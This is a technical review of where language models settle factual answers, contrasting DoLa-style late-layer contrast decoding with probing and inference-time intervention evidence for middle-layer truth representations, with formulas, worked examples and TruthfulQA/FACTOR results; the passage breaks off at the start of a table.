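# Where language models settle factual answers: middle-layer truth representations and final-layer sharpening

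## How a model's layers are read and changed

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and researchers with access to a model can inspect or alter the intermediate results at each layer. They have used this access to study where in the stack a model settles on a factual answer, such as the word that should follow "The capital of Washington State is". Two bodies of work seem to give conflicting answers.

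Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) use this example in *DoLa* to introduce a text-generation method that compares the final layer's prediction with an earlier layer's. In their illustration, the wrong answer "Seattle" has about the same probability at every layer, while the probability of "Olympia" rises towards the final layer. Their measurements on LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, are consistent with this. When the next token is part of a name or date, the model's provisional prediction is still changing in the last few layers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained simple classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the same model's internal activations. The most accurate classifier, at 83.3 per cent, used activations from layer 14, less than halfway through the model.

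Part of the difference comes from what each group measured. Chuang and colleagues examined the model just before it produces a token. Li and colleagues added a finished answer to each question and examined the model at the answer's last token, so in the Washington case their classifier would judge "Olympia" after the model had processed the word.

### Layers and the residual stream

The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the notation of a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

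$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier token positions and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position, which is how "Washington" can affect the vector at "is". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function to each position's vector separately, and interpretability researchers often credit it with recalling stored facts. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$, to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

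Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an early layer's contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream vector also has the same number of entries at every layer, so one can multiply it by the unembedding matrix at any layer, though the result may not be meaningful.

In this report, "middle layers" means roughly 30 to 70 per cent of a model's depth, and "late layers" means the last 20 per cent. In a 32-layer model, the middle layers are about 10 to 22 and the late layers are about 26 and up. Papers define these ranges differently.

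### Reading a layer

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads a layer with the model's own unembedding. If $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds, a model with $L$ layers computes its final scores from the stream at layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big) W_U$$

and the logit lens simply drops the sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

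The result is the token ranking the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. An answer's emergence depth is the first layer at which its token enters the top $k$ of this ranking, where $k$ varies by study. A high rank shows that the unembedding can already extract the token from that layer, but it does not show whether later layers use it.

A low rank is harder to interpret, since a layer may hold the same information in a form that the unembedding does not fit. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. They proposed a correction, the tuned lens, which passes the stream through a learned linear map and offset for each layer before decoding it:

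$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's own final distribution, without using labels for which answers are true. The lens's predictions are much more accurate than the plain lens's, but a good prediction shows only that the final output can be predicted from that layer. The model may not have computed that output yet, and Barez and colleagues warn that the learned maps can hide intermediate steps.

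A linear probe dispenses with the vocabulary. It is a classifier of the form

$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is an activation, $\theta$ a learned vector of weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues trained one such probe (without the constant) for every attention head in every layer, on four fifths of their labelled question–answer pairs, and measured accuracy on the remaining fifth. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and many heads did no better. Success on unseen examples shows that an activation contains information that separates the two classes. It does not show that the model uses the information, or that the information is truth and not something that happened to accompany truth in the training examples. One partial safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned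 labels and see how far its accuracy drops.

The weights $\theta$ define a direction in activation space, and there is a cruder way to get one. Average the activations for true statements, average those for false statements, and subtract:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{mm}} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer this difference-in-means direction because a probe fitted by logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. This happens when the model represents an unrelated feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. The probe then tilts away from the unrelated feature to separate the examples more cleanly. The difference of means does not tilt if the feature is equally common among true and false statements, but otherwise it includes the feature. For example, true sentences about which country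 a city is in also tend to pair words that often occur together, so a direction computed from such sentences alone may track association as much as truth. Clean separation along this direction, like a probe's accuracy, is correlational evidence.

### Changing a layer

One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe detects is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, two example statements labeled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored the residual stream at every position and layer. They then reran the Chicago prompt, replacing one vector at a time with its stored counterpart and letting the rest of the computation proceed, and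 measured how much the log-probability of "TRUE" rose relative to that of "FALSE".

Vectors in three places had a marked effect. The first group was at the city's name, and the second was at the end of the statement and its full stop, extending up to layer 15. The third was at the last position of the prompt, where the unembedding already gave words like "true". Marks and Tegmark inferred from the second group's position that it represented whether the whole statement was true, then tested this with probes and further interventions.

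Patching can test whether an activation is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour, depending on which run the activation is copied from (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it brings the behaviour back, the activation is sufficient to restore it. If copying an activation from the failing run into the working one destroys the behaviour, the original activation was necessary. The two tests can identify different components. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" using the word embeddings, an attention head and a single neuron. Corrupting any of these breaks the completion, but only the neuron can restore it alone. Even a sufficient component may not be the only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises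 the habit of calling whatever one has patched "the" mechanism when other pathways might work equally well. The Toronto experiment tests sufficiency, so it shows that the vectors over the full stop can shift the verdict, but not whether the verdict would fail without them.

Activation steering needs no second run. It adds a fixed vector $v$, commonly a probe's weights or a difference of means, with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

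$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Inference-time intervention, a method from Li and colleagues, shifts the outputs of selected attention heads along a chosen direction instead of shifting the whole residual stream. If the model's answers become more truthful, then activations along that direction can influence the output. However, the shift may work through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use, and a large shift can disturb several features at once.

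The opposite operation deletes a direction $w$ from the stream:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

A drop in performance after a deletion suggests that the model relied on the deleted information. If performance doesn't change, the model may not use that information, or it may store a second copy elsewhere.

### TruthfulQA and FACTOR

Most of the evidence on layers and factual answers rests on two benchmarks. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 adversarial questions in 38 categories. They are designed to draw out false statements that a model is likely to produce because people often write them, which the paper calls "imitative falsehoods". When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on that model and discarded those it consistently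 got right, which left 437. They then wrote the other 380 without this filter. The best-performing model in their main tests was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a human participant.

In the generation task, the model writes its own answer, which counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replied "No comment" would score perfectly, so studies also grade whether answers are informative and report the product of the two grades, true-times-informative. Chuang and colleagues report that LLaMA-33B was truthful on 62.5 per cent of questions and informative on 69.0 per cent, but scored only 31.7 per cent on the combined measure. This is well below the product of the two averages, probably because nearly all its uninformative answers were refusals, which count as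 truthful.

Human grading is expensive, so most studies have relied on GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on human verdicts. OpenAI no longer offers this evaluation through its interface, so *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested only the multiple-choice version of the benchmark.

The multiple-choice scores involve no writing. The model assigns a likelihood to each reference answer separately, as a continuation of the question, and never compares the options side by side. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single best answer gets a higher likelihood than every false one, as *LoFiT* (2024) sets out. MC2 is the true answers' share of the total likelihood:

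$$\mathrm{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} p(a)}{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} p(a) + \sum_{a \in \text{false}} p(a)}$$

MC3 is the proportion of true answers that outrank the false ones. Suppose a question has two true answers with likelihoods 0.05 (the best answer) and 0.01, and two false ones with 0.03 and 0.01. The model scores 1 on MC1, 0.6 on MC2 and 0.5 on MC3. Definitions vary between papers. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024), which defines MC3 as above, describes MC2 as the percentage of questions on which the true answers outweigh the false ones. Under that definition, the example would score 1 on MC2 instead of 0.6.

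An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive, so extra tokens cannot raise it. But methods that compare layers use contrasts between them, which can be positive. If a study adds up these contrasts without first converting them into probabilities, a longer answer can score higher or lower just because it is longer. Da Silva and colleagues found that the original DoLa evaluation had omitted this conversion.

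TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar form. Nearly all the models they tested did better on the new version than on the old, so they think past scores are probably sound. Their check covered models that choose among visible options, not probes trained on TruthfulQA's answers, which could have learned patterns of wording that have little to do with truth.

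FACTOR tests more ordinary facts. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, took passages from existing texts, kept one sentence as the true continuation, and had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, make small edits that turn it false. One passage continues with a judge becoming Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985; a false variant has 1987. The model under test sees the preceding text $t$ and succeeds if, of four continuations $c$, the true one has the highest average log-probability per token:

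$$\frac{\log p(c \mid t)}{|c|}$$

Dividing by the length $|c|$ keeps longer sentences from scoring lower just because they are longer. FACTOR has 2,994 examples from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news articles and 236 from expert question-answering. Guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy, and the best models in the 2023 tests reached 58, 68 and 56 per cent respectively. A method could plausibly help on FACTOR but not TruthfulQA, or the reverse, because the false answers in TruthfulQA are popular errors, while those in FACTOR are small alterations that few people have ever written.

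### Three meanings of "settled"

The prompt and the model's weights determine the final probabilities before the first layer runs, so in one sense the answer is settled from the start. Researchers who say that a model has settled an answer by some layer mean something narrower, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Researchers who say that a layer represents an answer may mean that the information is *present*, so that a reading tool can recover it from the layer's activations. Lenses and probes provide evidence of this. Or the researchers may mean that the information is *in use*, so that changing it at that layer changes the output. Establishing this requires an intervention. An answer can be present without being in use, for example when no later layer draws on it.

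In the strongest sense, the answer is *fixed*, meaning that later layers do not change the winning token. Chuang and colleagues use "decided" in roughly this sense for easy tokens. When LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, its provisional predictions for words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question, barely changed after the middle layers. A model may use information well before the answer is fixed. The vector over the full stop at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B influences the verdict on Chicago, but another 25 layers follow, and the patching result does not rule out that they could overturn the verdict.

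A model's probabilities can keep changing after its top answer has settled. For example, "Olympia" might become the top token at layer 20 with a probability of 0.4 and finish at 0.9. A model that always outputs its top token would answer "Olympia" at either probability, but one that samples in proportion to the probabilities would say it 90% of the time instead of 40%. MC2 also depends on the probabilities, so it could rise even if the top answer stayed the same.

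## The case that facts sharpen in the late layers

Chuang and colleagues gave the best-known version of the view that a model adds factual knowledge to its prediction in its late layers. In their Washington example, they suppose that "Seattle" is a grammatically plausible answer from the start, whereas "Olympia" gains probability after "the higher layers inject more factual knowledge". If they are right, the change in the prediction between layers contains a clue to the correct answer that the final prediction alone does not.

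In its strongest form, the view concerns only the position from which the model predicts the next token. Earlier layers, or the vectors at other positions, may already hold information about Washington's capital. For the view to be correct, the relative probabilities of the right answer and its rivals at the prediction position must still shift in the upper layers, and the shift must help the right answer more often than it helps the wrong ones.

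### What earlier studies suggested

Chuang and colleagues based their expectation partly on studies of BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks and can use the words on both sides. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained classifiers on BERT's activations to recover eight kinds of linguistic information. Parts of speech became readable first, followed by sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled "toronto" a city. In higher layers, after identifying it as the object of "smoked", they labelled it an organization.

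This order is consistent with the idea that early layers handle form and later ones handle meaning, though Chuang and colleagues say only that earlier work had "loosely shown" this. Tenney and colleagues found that grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, but information about meaning was generally spread across all 24 layers of the network. They did not test knowledge of the world, such as which city is a capital.

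In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave a 12-layer BERT prompts like "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked for individual MLP neurons that contributed to the right answer. They scored each neuron by raising its activation in steps from zero to its normal value and adding up how strongly the answer's probability responded. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, about four per fact. Switching these neurons off lowered the right answer's probability by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 per cent. Most of these neurons were in the topmost layers.

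Of the older findings, this one most directly supports the view that factual knowledge is in the late layers, and it includes an intervention. But Dai and colleagues examined only the neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so they would have missed any neuron that recalled facts about Ireland at the word "Ireland".

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's embeddings. This lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored one vector at a time to its original value, testing every token position. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong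 effects, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising because the model's prediction comes from there.

Chuang and colleagues cite this work for the narrower point that one can edit facts by changing particular MLP layers. Those layers are in the middle of the model, so the study does not show that facts are stored late. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that middle-layer MLPs recall a subject's properties at the subject's position, and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt. This helps the late-layer view because the prediction could change late even if the model had retrieved the fact much earlier. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), still uses the same three studies as the rationale for layer contrast.

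### Divergence from the final layer

To see when predictions stop changing, Chuang and colleagues decoded the even-numbered layers of LLaMA-7B with the logit lens and compared each result with the final layer's prediction. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}$$

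where $x$ runs over the vocabulary. The JSD is zero if the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$ or about 0.69, if they give no probability to any of the same tokens.

In the model's answer to the Nobel Prize question, the JSD stayed very high into the upper layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but it was already very small in the middle layers for function words and copied phrases. Chuang and colleagues conclude that for names and dates the model is "potentially injecting more factual knowledge into the predictions" in the late layers. The caution in "potentially" is appropriate because the JSD measures how much a prediction has yet to change, and a change towards a wrong name would also produce a high JSD.

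One answer is also a small sample, so an appendix reports a larger check on about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text in which annotators marked the names. At each token, Chuang and colleagues recorded which even-numbered layer diverged most from the final one. For tokens outside names, this was layer 0 (the word embeddings, before any layer has run) in 76 per cent of cases and one of layers 22 to 30 in 22 per cent. For tokens in names, it was layer 0 in 36 per cent of cases and one of layers 22 to 30 in 58 per cent.

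The difference is large, but names are an imperfect stand-in for facts. Predicting a surname that repeats one from the previous sentence takes no knowledge of the world. The model also did not write the news text, so it may have predicted an ordinary word where a name came next, as Chuang and colleagues acknowledge.

The tally also fits poorly with gradual sharpening. For a quarter of name tokens, the prediction that differed most from the final one came from layer 30, only two layers from the end. If predictions moved steadily closer to the final one, the earliest layer's prediction would always differ most. The mismatch may arise because JSD has an upper limit. When the earlier predictions all have little in common with the final one, they all score near that limit, and small differences determine which is highest.

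In *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) made a similar measurement on LLaMA-2-7B, which also has 32 layers, and found the same pattern for "Sun Yat-sen", "Chinese Revolution" and "1911". They then tracked the candidates at the step where the model wrote "Sun". The probabilities of "Li", "Ma", "Lin", "Dr", "Sun" and "Chen" all rose sharply from low values in the upper layers, while those of other candidates grew more gently. The late change therefore comes mainly from names, but the wrong surnames rose along with the right one. In this example, a late rise distinguishes names from other words better than it distinguishes the right name from wrong ones.

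More recent measurements with the tuned lens also show many factual tokens becoming the top prediction in late layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that, in two 32-layer models, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while the first token of a multi-token factual answer did so only around layer 25.

### How DoLa chooses a token

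DoLa bases a decoding method, a procedure for choosing each next token from the model's predictions, on this observation. The method needs no further training or outside source of facts.

The method requires choosing a range of candidate layers in advance. Chuang and colleagues divided each model's layers into two to four buckets of consecutive layers and used validation data to pick one bucket for each task. For LLaMA-7B, they chose between layers 0 to 15 and layers 16 to 31, and considered only even-numbered layers as candidates.

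At every step of the text, DoLa then computes the final layer's distribution $q_N$ and, with the same unembedding, a distribution $q_j$ for every candidate layer $j$. The candidate with the largest divergence from the final layer becomes the premature layer $M$:

$$M = \arg\max_j \, \mathrm{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j)$$

The method takes the maximum because the model must have changed its prediction considerably after that layer, which makes it more likely that the later layers added knowledge. The chosen layer can differ from one token to the next.

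Each token $x$ then receives a score for how much its probability has grown:

$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

This applies only to tokens that the final layer already considers plausible, meaning those with

$$q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w), \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

All other tokens get a score of minus infinity. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which the model uses to pick its next token. DoLa tends to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues also apply a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The procedure slows generation by 1 to 8 per cent.

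Suppose that after "The capital of Washington State is" the final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.40 and "Olympia" 0.35. A model that always takes its top token would answer "Seattle". Suppose also that one candidate layer gives them 0.38 and 0.05, and a later candidate gives them 0.40 and 0.25. If we treat all other tokens as a single outcome, the JSD from the final layer is about 0.095 for the earlier candidate and 0.008 for the later one, so DoLa subtracts the earlier one. The growth ratios are

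$$\frac{0.40}{0.38} \approx 1.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.35}{0.05} = 7$$

Applying softmax to the logarithms of the ratios gives probabilities proportional to the ratios themselves, so over these two tokens "Olympia" gets $7/(7+1.05)$, or about 87 per cent. If the later candidate had been the premature layer, "Olympia" would have got only 58 per cent.

The plausibility threshold in this example is 0.04, a tenth of the probability of "Seattle". Without it, a nonsense token that grew from 0.00001 to 0.001 would have a ratio of 100 and be chosen. The threshold also keeps easy predictions from being overridden. If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.95 at both layers, its ratio is just 1, but it is still chosen because no other token reaches the threshold of 0.095.

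DoLa scores tokens above the threshold by how many times their probability has grown, and gives the final probability no separate weight. If "Spokane", another city in the state, rises from 0.01 to 0.08, its ratio is 8, and DoLa gives it 50 per cent to 44 for "Olympia", although its final probability in the model is much lower. The formula doesn't measure truth, so DoLa helps only if true answers usually grow by a larger factor than their plausible rivals. The surnames that rose alongside "Sun" show that this is not guaranteed.

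### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA models with 32, 40, 60 and 80 layers. Besides TruthfulQA and FACTOR, they used StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The table shows percentages first with ordinary decoding, then with DoLa.

| | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
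| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA, MC3 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 22.7 → 34.3 |
| Truthful answers | 30.4 → 42.1 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 50.2 → 54.3 |
| Informative answers | 96.3 → 98.3 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 84.5 → 94.7 |
| True-times-informative | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
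| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

With DoLa, the true-times-informative score rose by 12 to 17 points in all four models, but not always for the same reason. In the 7B and 13B models, the share of truthful answers rose by 10 points or more, while informativeness hardly changed. In the 33B model, truthfulness fell, but the combined score rose because "I have no comment" dropped from 38 to 8 per cent of replies. For a question about the effects of red shoes, ordinary decoding produced a refusal to comment, while DoLa produced the answer that they make it harder to hide. In other cases, DoLa corrected a popular error in the 33B model's answers. The date given for the official signing of the Declaration of Independence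 was July 4, 1776 with ordinary decoding and August 2 with DoLa.

On multiple choice, the large gains are in MC2 and MC3. MC1 improved clearly in the 7B model and barely or not at all in the others. Chuang and colleagues consider MC1 more prone to fluctuation because it is a winner-takes-all measure. The MC2 gains come partly from leaving out the final softmax, the step that converts the model's outputs into probabilities. The researchers omitted it because scores were higher without it. Restoring it lowered the 7B model's MC2 score from 63.8 to 52.2, which halved the gain, but lowered its MC1 score only from 32.2 to 31.9.

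On the 7B model, DoLa can also be compared with inference-time intervention (ITI), the steering method of Li and colleagues. DoLa scores higher on MC1 (32.2 against 25.9), while ITI scores higher on true-times-informative answers (43.5 against 40.8). The ITI figures match those that Li and colleagues had published, and their unmodified model scored 30.5 on the true-times-informative measure, compared with 26.9 in the DoLa experiments. Each method therefore improved on its own baseline by 13 to 14 points. ITI raised the share of truthful answers more, by 17.5 points against 11.7, but Li and colleagues found its directions using labelled answers to 5 per cent of TruthfulQA's questions, which DoLa did not use. The two methods work about equally well, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer late layers to middle ones.

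DoLa also worked on MPT-7B, a model from another company, raising its true-times-informative score from 26.6 to 46.0. But on GPT-2 Medium, which has only 335 million parameters, it lowered accuracy on FACTOR's news examples from 41.0 to 22.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that small models learn too few facts for their layers to differ in useful ways. That explanation would fit the late-layer view, but they did not test it separately.

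### Which layers to subtract

The best candidate layers varied by task. Using validation, Chuang and colleagues chose the highest bucket for TruthfulQA in every model: layers 16 to 31 of 32 in the 7B model, 20 to 39 of 40 in the 13B, 40 to 59 of 60 in the 33B and 60 to 79 of 80 in the 65B. They chose the lowest bucket for FACTOR and GSM8K in every model. They also used the lowest bucket for StrategyQA, but took that setting from GSM8K without validating it separately. Hugging Face's implementation of DoLa lets users set the candidate layers to "low" or "high".

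Chuang and colleagues attribute the split to the kind of text in each task. TruthfulQA's answers are short, and a few factual words decide whether they are true. Contrasting with an upper layer suits these words because their probabilities are still changing there. FACTOR's continuations are long sentences full of ordinary words, whose predictions have stopped changing by the upper layers. They argue that a lower layer can work for all the tokens in such a sentence. For reasoning tasks, they suggest that subtracting lower layers helps because those layers lack reasoning ability.

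This is plausible, but it limits what the results can show about late knowledge. The growth in a token's probability since layer 4 includes everything the middle layers contributed. When DoLa improves FACTOR scores by subtracting a layer from the lower half of the model, the improvement might come from facts added in the middle layers, facts added in the late layers, or better use of context anywhere between the subtracted layer and the last.

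Even on TruthfulQA, DoLa's scores do not depend much on subtracting an upper layer. Chuang and colleagues tested a variant that always subtracts layer 0, so probability gained at layer 5 counts as much as probability gained at layer 30. With this variant, the 7B model scored 31.6 on MC1 and 61.7 on MC2, close to the 32.2 and 63.8 it scored with regular DoLa. The 33B model scored slightly higher on MC1 with the variant, at 31.4 against 30.5.

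A second variant of DoLa gives the late-layer view better support. Chuang and colleagues used the same premature layer for every token, and for TruthfulQA they used validation to select layer 30 of 32 in the 7B model and layer 38 of 40 in the 13B model. MC1 rose to 34.5 and 33.0, well above the scores with regular DoLa. These gains reflect only the last two layers, so something there favours true answers over false ones in the two smaller models. But in the two larger models, the two halves of the data led to different layers (50 and 38 of 60 in one model, 36 and 72 of 80 in the other), and MC1 was lower than with ordinary decoding.

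The choice of premature layer matters. When Chuang and colleagues picked it at random, FACTOR accuracy fell below that of ordinary decoding in the three larger models, by as much as 8 points. In the 7B model, random layers still improved accuracy slightly, but by less than half as much as DoLa did on both subsets.

Later methods keep the premise but avoid relying on a single layer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) describe one such method, SLED, in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*. It contrasts the final layer with the early ones to estimate the knowledge stored in the model, then adjusts the output towards that estimate. *SLED* reports better factual accuracy for LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

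Wu and colleagues instead measure how suddenly each candidate token's probability rose. Their method, END, takes the token's probabilities over a range of layers, divides them by their sum, and computes the entropy of the result. The entropy is low if most of the probability appeared in only a few layers. END then multiplies the token's final probability by $e^{-\lambda H}$, where $H$ is the entropy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that over three layers "Seattle" goes from 0.38 to 0.39 to 0.40, and "Olympia" from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.35. The entropies are about 1.10 and 0.80, and with $\lambda = 2$ "Olympia" gets 61 per cent of the two tokens' combined probability. Unlike DoLa, END still takes account of each token's final-layer probability.

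On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, END raised the true-times-informative score from 39.4 to 61.2, compared with 49.0 for DoLa in the same tests. As with DoLa on the larger LLaMA models, part of the gain came from a drop in refusals, from 20 to 6 per cent of replies, but truthful answers also rose from 58.4 to 66.7 per cent. On MC1, where the model cannot refuse, the score rose only from 33.5 to 34.4.

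## The case that truth is represented in the middle layers

DoLa and END use changes in token probabilities across layers as clues to the right answer. Researchers who use probes and steering look for representations of truth in the activations, and find them most clearly around the middle of the model.

The strongest version of this view is that by the middle layers, a model has already computed whether a statement is true. It represents the result in much the same way whether the statement is about cities, numbers or Spanish words. The later layers would then use that result to produce the output, mainly by putting it into words, and might lose part of it. This would explain how a model can give a false answer even though its activations distinguish that answer from a true one.

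### Probing the attention heads

Li and colleagues built 5,918 labelled question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA and trained a probe on each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) to predict the labels. The accurate probes were mostly in the early and middle layers, and only a few heads stood out in any one layer. The best head, in layer 14, reached 83.3 per cent accuracy, and a single probe trained on all the heads together did only slightly better, at 84.4 per cent.

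Li and colleagues found a gap of about 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, which they take as a sign that the intermediate layers contain information that does not reach the output. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks. The probe only has to classify finished answers as true or false, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The model has to write an answer to a question designed to elicit a common misconception, and guessing would score far lower.

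The probe's accuracy may also be somewhat inflated. TruthfulQA lists about three true and four false answers per question, and many of the true ones paraphrase each other. Li and colleagues describe a random split of the question-answer pairs, so answers to one question could have ended up in both the training and the validation set. A probe could then do well partly because it had been trained on similar answers. This overlap would not obviously favour layer 14 over layer 30, though.

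### Inference-time intervention

Steering is a stronger test. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by probe accuracy, kept the top $K$, and shifted the output of each one along its own truth direction. With $h'_\ell$ again standing for the stream once the attention part of layer $\ell$ has made its addition, the modified layer computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_{i} Q_\ell^i\Big(\mathrm{Att}_\ell^i\big(P_\ell^i h_{\ell-1}\big) + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell^i\,\theta_\ell^i\Big)$$

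Here $P_\ell^i$ maps the stream into the smaller space of head $i$, $\mathrm{Att}_\ell^i$ brings in information from other token positions, and $Q_\ell^i$ maps the result back. The added term is the product of the truth direction $\theta_\ell^i$, the standard deviation $\sigma_\ell^i$ of the head's activations along that direction, and a strength $\alpha$ that is the same for all heads. An $\alpha$ of 15 therefore moves a head's output by 15 standard deviations. For heads outside the top $K$, $\theta_\ell^i$ is zero.

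None of the three factors depends on the text, so the method adds the same vector to a given layer at every step of the answer. The vector can therefore become a permanent part of the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output.

Li and colleagues had no theory of how strong the shift should be, so they tried a range of settings on LLaMA-7B, using 81 questions to find the directions and compare the settings. As the shift got stronger, the true-times-informative score rose and then fell as the model increasingly replied "I have no comment". They chose 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$.

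ITI produced its largest gains in Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. The true-times-informative score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent in Alpaca and from 51.5 to 74.0 per cent in Vicuna. Multiple-choice accuracy rose much less, from 27.8 to 31.9 per cent in Alpaca and from 33.3 to 38.9 per cent in Vicuna. In the original LLaMA-7B, putting sample questions with truthful answers into the prompt scored 49.5, compared with 43.5 for ITI and 51.4 for the two combined.

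To check that the direction mattered, Li and colleagues compared several directions in LLaMA-7B, each at its best intervention strength. One came from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a direction that separates paired true and false answers without using their labels. The last column shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the intervention moved the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

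| Direction | Strength $\alpha$ | True-times-informative | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 30.5 | 0 |
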